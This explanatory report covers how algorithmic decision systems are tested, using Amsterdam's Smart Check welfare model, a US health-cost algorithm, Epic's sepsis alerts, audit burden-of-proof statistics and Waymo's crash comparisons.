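Random checks provide evidence of what a system misses. If the benefits agency investigates 90 of its 900 unflagged claims, chosen at random, and finds errors in 9, it has probably missed about 90 errors in all. With enough checks, a tester can estimate the missed errors for each group separately. The drawback is that the agency has to investigate people it has no reason to suspect. A bank can do something similar by approving a few randomly chosen applicants just below its cut-off, though it risks losing money.

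Testers can also use differences between decision-makers. Suppose two caseworkers are assigned similar files by rota. For claimants from group A, the first opens 100 investigations and finds 50 errors, and the second opens 150 and finds 60. The second caseworker's 50 extra investigations found only 10 more errors, a hit rate of 20%. If the extra investigations in group B had a hit rate of 40%, caseworkers were probably investigating members of A on weaker evidence. This method avoids the problem of infra-marginality because it compares only borderline cases. It assumes that the second caseworker would have investigated everyone the first did, and some more. Gaebler and Goel note that a study of bail by Arnold and others (2018) used such differences, but that the method works only where cases are assigned close to randomly and the records show who decided each one.

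None of these methods corrects for bias in the record used to judge whether a decision was right. A search can show whether a car held contraband, but a caseworker's opinion that a claim looked suspicious may reflect prejudice. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that in the 1980s used past admissions to build a program for sorting applicants. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people from immigrant backgrounds. It would have scored well on a test that treated those selectors' choices as correct.

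### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications, raised nearly all of these problems. The city's caseworkers read every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and save €2.4 million a year.

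The fullest account of the project is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city took many precautions. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and the model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and consulted Deloitte. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry on the model, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision. Staff also had training and instructions meant to keep them from relying too much on the model.

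The city also consulted its Participation Council, made up of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned only from people whom officials had chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

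Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

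Comparing rates between the groups suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. Becker's outcome test suggests bias against Dutch applicants instead, because flags on them were right less often (60% of the time, against 67% for non-Dutch applicants). But the model used the same cut-off score, 0.56, for everyone, so the difference in hit rates must come from how risk was spread within each group, or from the same score corresponding to different levels of risk in the two groups.

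No choice of cut-off would have satisfied every measure. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Suppose a model had flagged 40% of each group, and 60% of its flags in each group had been correct. It would have wrongly flagged 16% of each group. That is 30% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating but 40% of the non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating.

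The city decided to equalise wrong flags as a share of everyone in each group, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. To do this, its analysts reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had needed investigating, they gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse for applicants who had not needed investigating.

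Ionescu and colleagues describe the standard formula for reweighting, which divides the number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated by the number observed. If the data contain 300 investigation-worthy non-Western applicants where 250 would be expected, each receives a weight of 250 ÷ 300, or 0.83. In simulations of medical predictions, Ionescu and colleagues found that reweighting can make two groups look more equal mainly by making predictions worse for one of them. When a minority had more true cases than the majority, about three-quarters of the improvement in parity came from additional missed cases in the minority. Overall accuracy barely changed, so checking it would not have revealed these missed cases.

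In Amsterdam, reweighting seemed to work. Before reweighting, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then used it on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023.

| Who was more likely to get a wrong flag | By nationality | By sex |
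|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot reversed the original model's biases. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked for. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

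Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which would explain the excess of flags but not who received them. Chance may have contributed. If men and women each submitted half the applications, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher among women would mean 98 wrong flags for women and 80 for men, a gap that chance alone could produce.

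The baseline is also uncertain. According to the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes in its methodology that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison uses caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as probably the first of its kind. It required the journalists to trust the city's figures. They found no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

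### The dispute over what Smart Check proves

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, considers the project "fundamentally a bad idea" that no technical correction could have saved. Before the pilot, he warned that balancing the model by migration background might still leave it unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. He also questions whether a government may use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. Amnesty International takes a similar position and calls for a ban on risk profiling by governments (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

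Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, who had their own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people, and notes that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old system discriminated, but doesn't think this justifies adding an algorithm.

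A case at another Dutch agency supports Berkers's concern about human decisions. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. According to figures in Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV*, these people accounted for 44% of the files in one region but 74% of the fines. Assuming no more than one fine per file, their files were about 3.6 times as likely to lead to a fine as other files. This comparison does not rule out differences in what the people had done.

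The pilot is good evidence that this version of Smart Check was not ready to replace caseworkers. It cannot show that every such model would fail, and a successful pilot would not have answered de Zwart's objection to profiling. The pilot also shows the value of testing a system in use, because the city's earlier checks had suggested that the model was fairer and more accurate. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as treating almost all groups more equally than caseworkers do.

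## How do we know that the test itself is sound?

Amsterdam tested Smart Check before the pilot, and the results were misleading. A test, like any measuring instrument, can be wrong. Validity is how well a test supports the conclusion drawn from it, and reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is reliable, but it is not a valid test for fever because it would show fevers in healthy people.

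Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied social scientists' methods to AI. They treat validity as a matter of degree, to be argued for with several kinds of evidence. Salaudeen and others (2025), as summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), distinguish five kinds of validity: whether a test measures the intended concept, covers all of it, agrees with an accepted standard, gives results that hold in other settings, and takes account of the effects of its own use.

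### Measuring the intended thing

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate four levels of measurement: a broad concept, an explicit definition, the instruments and the resulting measurements. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The broad concept covers every group and every kind of insult. Testers might narrow the concept to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text by patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The instruments might be trained annotators and a rule for adding up the patterns they find. The measurement is the total for each text.

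People with disabilities might object that the definition leaves out texts that call them "inspirational". A programmer can fix a bug that drops one pattern from the total, but correcting this omission requires changing the definition, not counting more carefully. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the instruments. This makes it hard for people who understand the harm, but not the software, to object to the definition.

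Many AI benchmarks lack evidence that they measure what they are meant to. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended thing, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. One example is a mathematics exam that bans calculators, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A high score on it does not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

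### Predicting results in use and in other places

A test can measure a real ability and still fail to predict what happens in use. Chatbots' scores on medical licensing exam questions, for example, did not predict how well people would identify illnesses with a chatbot's help. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence of a similar problem with AI agents, whose test results do not support the productivity claims based on them. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean, Kearns and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks, and 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

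Checking a prediction requires something to compare it with. The review of evidence on loss of control did not check for agreement with an accepted standard because no such standard exists for the dangers it covers. Testers of a sepsis alert have more to compare its predictions with, because doctors can review patients' records and hospitals can count deaths.

A test that works in one place may not work in another. For instance, annotators' guidelines that list English insults would miss most insults in Somali. Wallach and colleagues therefore want testers to re-examine validity in every new context. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) would have the provider supply evidence of what a system can do and require the organisation using it to justify why that evidence applies locally. The UK's National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible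 for measurement standards, asked in September 2026 for evidence on gaps in AI testing. In *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, a post about this request, Crick (2026) notes that a prospective user needs to know the test conditions, the uncertainty and how far the results apply in their own setting.

### Agreement between raters and between repeats

Many tests depend on people's judgements, so testers should check whether two people judge the same case the same way. Bean, Kearns and colleagues checked this in their own review by having two experts code each of 46 papers. Agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. On a yes-or-no question, two experts with that score would give the same answer 76% of the time. The review's percentages are therefore better read as rough estimates.

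Clearer instructions can change the results. When annotators in the ARIA pilot first judged whether applications had broken a rule, 29% of their clear answers were "yes". NIST also lists 267 labels made after calibration, which was meant to get annotators to apply the question in the same way. Only 18% of these were "yes", and none were undecided. These totals don't show whether two annotators agreed about the same conversation. To find that out, testers need to compare labels case by case.

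Some testers now use language models as raters, and 17% of the reviewed benchmarks did so at least in part. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice using the same theory of measurement. Two copies of one model may agree on almost everything because they make the same mistakes. But disagreement between people is sometimes informative. If older and younger raters differ about whether a joke is insulting, averaging their ratings hides the difference.

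Repeated tests should also agree. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom an algorithm rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, based on pupils' test scores. A teacher's ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the score was probably measuring something else. If an AI system performs worse in June than in January, however, the test may be unreliable or the system itself may have changed. Testers can tell which by running the test twice in the same week.

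Jacobs and Wallach also describe a fault in the UK's Universal Credit benefits system that repeating the measurement would have exposed. The system measured income over a one-month period that began when someone applied. A worker who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Moving the start date by a few days would have changed the result, even though the worker's wages were the same.

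### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of needs

In the best-known failure of this kind, a US health algorithm was good at predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied this commercial product, which health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy, or substitute measure, for need.

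A large academic hospital provided the algorithm's scores along with insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues then checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, whatever their race:

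average illness of Black patients with score R = average illness of white patients with score R

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers attributed the difference to unequal access to care. If a white patient's care costs $9,000 a year and an equally ill Black patient's care costs $7,200, an algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost will rank the white patient as needier, even if it predicts both costs perfectly.

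A test that compared predicted with actual costs would not have revealed the problem, because it would have used the same proxy as the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by using measures of health. They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of patients selected for extra help who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

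The number of recorded conditions is itself a proxy for health. People who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the true gap may have been larger. The simulation also shows only who would have been selected, not how many patients would have been healthier as a result.

The researchers took their findings to Optum, the company that sold the algorithm. Optum repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, finding 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company then worked with the researchers on a new proxy that combined predicted costs with predicted health.

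Optum nevertheless called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use much more than cost to select patients, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. This is a reasonable point about patients whose doctors made the decision, since a doctor could correct a low score. It is weaker for patients near the top cut-off, where selection was automatic and depended only on the score. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, told PBS it was "truly inconceivable" that other companies' algorithms did not have the same problem, though the study had examined only one algorithm.

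### A sepsis alert outside its developer's data

Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes during their stay. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

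The researchers measured how well the scores separated patients with and without sepsis. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and doctors had treated many of those patients in good time without the alert. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so it might have helped one patient for about every 38 stays with an alert.

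Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a co-author said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

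Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They compared the sites at whatever threshold caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
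|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version was clearly better than the old one, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were fairly accurate. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model locally.

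The last row of the table matters too. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. Leaving them out is fair when judging the scores the model does produce. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the alert can help should include them, which lowers Michigan's rate from 60% to about 42%.

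The alert may also have affected the measure used to judge it. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, so this effect was probably small. Like the 2021 study, this one did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

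How researchers count a model's scores can change the result, even when the model and patients stay the same. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The first figure helps show whether the model ever flagged the right patients, while the second is closer to what a nurse needs to know when looking at a single score.

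### Validating a test before relying on it

Suppose a regulator wants a quick test for sepsis alerts. For two weeks, nurses on several wards use an alert while testers measure how soon patients with sepsis receive antibiotics. The regulator hopes that this will predict whether the alert saves lives over a year. It could check the test in six steps:

1. State the claim. "The alert works" is too vague. A better claim is "On general wards with at least one nurse for every eight patients, alerts that pass reduce deaths from sepsis within a year." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns against saying that AI improves something without specifying the treatment, the effect measured and the period.

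2. Register the analysis. Before seeing any data, the testers publish their definition of sepsis, the pass mark and the rules for leaving patients out. Otherwise they could choose between an AUC of 0.86 and one of 0.62 after seeing both. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* also recommends setting the standard of evidence in advance. It argues that no single accuracy level suits every system, because errors differ in how serious and how reversible they are.

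3. Try the test on good and bad systems. The testers need alerts whose effect on deaths earlier trials have established. They can also spoil an alert on purpose, for example by shuffling the scores among patients or delaying every warning by two hours. If a spoiled alert passes, the test needs repair.

4. Have two teams repeat it. Each team tests the same 40 alerts without seeing the other's results. If both fail 8 alerts but only 2 of them are the same, the matching totals are no comfort, since chance alone would produce an overlap of one or two.

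5. Compare the results with what happens later. The testers follow the alerts into hospitals and count deaths against a suitable baseline. If hospitals never use the alerts that failed, however, nobody will learn how many of them would have saved lives.

6. Publish the error. The regulator reports how many bad alerts passed and how many good ones failed, with margins of uncertainty. It should keep the two numbers separate, because a single average could hide a serious weakness.

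The third step is often the hardest, because few deployed systems have been through a good trial. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* shows what developers of a new assessment can do at an early stage. It describes trials of a new method on two real systems, a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviews with six experts. These gave early evidence that assessors can use the method and that it finds real problems. They could not show how often the method passes a bad system, and the paper calls for larger and longer studies.

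### What a pass or a fail is worth

Even a test with low error rates can produce many wrong verdicts. Suppose regulators test 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe, and the test fails 90% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones. Then 90 unsafe systems and 90 safe systems fail, so half of the failing verdicts are wrong.

| | Unsafe | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 90 | 90 | 180 |
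| Pass | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 systems that fail are sound. The test wrongly fails only a small proportion of sound systems, but there are nine times as many of them. A pass is more informative, because only 10 of the 820 systems that pass are unsafe, or 1.2%, compared with 10% before the test. In general:

share of failures that are correct = unsafe systems that fail ÷ all systems that fail

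The share of failed systems that are actually unsafe depends on how common unsafe systems are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were unsafe, the same test would fail 9 of them along with 99 safe ones, so just 8% of the failed systems would be unsafe. If 500 were unsafe, the share would be 90%. A regulator that publishes a test's error rates should therefore also estimate how many of the systems it tests are unsafe.

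An obvious remedy is to repeat the test. The next table shows what happens to the original 1,000 systems under different rules. In the first four rows, errors are independent from one test to the next, so a sound system that failed once by mistake is no more likely than any other sound system to fail again.

| Rule for failing a system | Unsafe systems that fail | Sound systems that fail | Failures that are correct | Unsafe systems that pass |
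|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one test | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| Fails both of two tests | 81 | 9 | 90% | 19 |
| Fails at least one of two tests | 99 | 171 | 37% | 1 |
| Fails at least two of three tests | 97 | 25 | 79% | 3 |
| Any of these rules, if every test makes the same errors | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |

With two independent tests, the regulator has to choose between wrongly failing fewer sound systems and letting fewer unsafe ones pass. A third test lowers both error rates compared with a single test. But if every test makes the same errors, repeating the test doesn't reduce them. Real tests usually fall between these two cases, because some errors come from chance and others from a fault in the method.

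Jacobs and Wallach explain the same point with a ruler. Each measurement of a person's height is the true height plus an error:

measurement = true height + error

If measurements of a person's height are as likely to be too high as too low, the errors cancel out over many measurements, and the average approaches the true height. If the ruler's first centimetre has broken off, every measurement is a centimetre too high, and so is the average. Heights on dating websites have a similar fault, because both men and women exaggerate, men more often and by more.

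Two teams can agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same flawed measure. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, although police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement could create a false sense of security. To be less likely to repeat the first team's errors, the second team should use different staff, different records and a different measure of the outcome. For COMPAS, that might mean confidential surveys that ask people about crimes they have committed. These surveys have their own errors, but those errors do not depend on whom the police arrest.

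## How much evidence is enough, and how often must a test be repeated?

Even a sound test can end without a clear answer. Suppose the law allows a benefits agency to accuse at most 1 in 100 honest claimants of fraud. A tester follows up 100 randomly chosen honest claimants and finds that the agency accused one of them. The true rate could be far below the limit or five times the limit. Whether the agency may keep using its fraud model then depends on who has the legal burden of proof.

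### Safe until shown harmful, or the reverse

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. A statistician begins with a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. Cen and Alur write g(f) for the amount by which a system f exceeds a legal limit, so the system complies if g(f) is zero or less. The auditor can start from either of two defaults:

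presumption of compliance: g(f) ≤ 0, unless the evidence shows that g(f) > 0

presumption of non-compliance: g(f) > 0, unless the evidence shows that g(f) ≤ 0

The table shows both applied to the benefits agency, using the common standard that a test should wrongly overturn the default no more than 5% of the time.

| | Presumed to comply | Presumed not to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof | The tester | The agency |
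| Verdict if 1 claimant in 100 was wrongly accused | The model stays in use | The model stays out of use |
| Evidence that would overturn the default | At least 4 wrong accusations in 100 | No wrong accusations in 299 |
| Who gains from a small sample | The agency | Nobody, because the agency needs data to win approval |

The choice of null hypothesis can affect how much data employers share with auditors. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's hiring-audit law mentions statistical significance without specifying a null hypothesis. If auditors presume compliance, employers have a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Cen and Alur add that a significance test can reject its null hypothesis but never confirm it, so an auditor who presumes compliance and finds "no significant evidence of bias" may have looked at too few cases.

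Drug regulators presume that a new medicine is unproven, while most software goes into use without any such hurdle. Neither default suits every system, because both kinds of mistake can hurt people. With driverless cars, approving a dangerous car leads to deaths, but so does keeping a safe one off the road while people go on driving drunk or tired. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, cites modelling in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't settle who has to prove that the cars are slightly safer.

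A regulator can also choose a default between the two. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the default was that AI-supported screening was worse, until the data ruled out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. This put the burden of proof on the new method, but the trial only had to show that it was not much worse than the old one.

### How many trials without a failure?

Under a presumption of danger, the simplest way to pass is to run many trials without a single failure. If a system fails at a rate F, the chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − F, and the chance that it gets through n independent trials is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To exclude a failure rate of F with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that a system with that rate would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

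(1 − F)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)

For a failure rate F of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. The approximation 3 ÷ F gives 3,000. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials, and a second raises it to about 6,300.

The rule can reject good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. The trials must also be independent. If a tester takes 2,995 claims from one office in one week, a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year will not show up in any of them, and the sample provides much less evidence than 2,995 independent trials would.

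*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the rule to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this.

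That figure is a minimum because it assumes no fatal crashes, and real cars will sometimes have them. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers are safer, they would need more than 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the equivalent distances are far shorter, at 3.9 million miles without an injury, 125 million to estimate the injury rate and 161 million to show a 20% improvement.

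Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. That conclusion depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If driverless cars cut deaths by 82%, they would have almost an 80% chance of covering 435 million miles with at most one death, which would be enough to show that their death rate was below the 2013 human rate. Kalra and Paddock also warn that the human rate changes over time. By 2013 it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, largely because ordinary cars had become safer.

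### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows how many crashes per million miles injured anyone, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
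| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Over 271 million miles, this comes to about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common. By the standards of Kalra and Paddock's calculation, that distance is more than enough to show a difference in injuries this large.

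The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three over this distance. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death, so even a record with no deaths would have been slightly too short. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths and says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

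The measured benefit depends as much on the human baseline as on the cars. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the reduction looks much larger in San Francisco because the baseline there is almost three times as high. Waymo's researchers built the baseline from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main finding does not depend on it.

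Other objections concern the kind of driving and drivers being compared. Analysts have criticized the comparison because Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it cannot show whether a Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to measure the effect on roads as they are. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models. The baseline also does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Robotaxis drive some miles with nobody inside to get hurt, but this probably explains little of the difference, because crashes that set off an airbag were 82%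 rarer too, and those can happen in an empty car.

### What outsiders can check

Waymo did this analysis itself, so it is not an independent test by the definition used here. But its researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can check much of the work. US law requires companies to report crashes of driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo publishes the report number of each crash it counted, how it classified the crash and how many miles its cars drove in each area, so anyone can look up a crash and redo the calculations.

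The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, did its own study, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents from the reports for 2021 to 2024, leaving 736 crashes involving several companies' cars. They kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This removed the minor crashes that human drivers tend not to report, whereas Waymo had allowed for unreported crashes by raising the human crash rate.

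IIHS found that Waymo's cars, over about 50 million miles, had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own, which is reassuring because the two teams handled under-reporting differently. Results for all police-reportable crashes varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

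Even so, both studies depend on Waymo's own figure for its driverless miles. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS had to accept that figure. If it were 20% too high, both teams would have underestimated the crash rate. No other company discloses its driverless miles, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for the others. It counted 50 crashes of Cruise cars and 10 of Zoox cars, but nobody outside those companies can tell which had the better record. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system of data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

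### Freeways, roadworks and school buses

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It suspended them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents and reports a recall of about 4,000 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began restoring freeway rides on 29 July.

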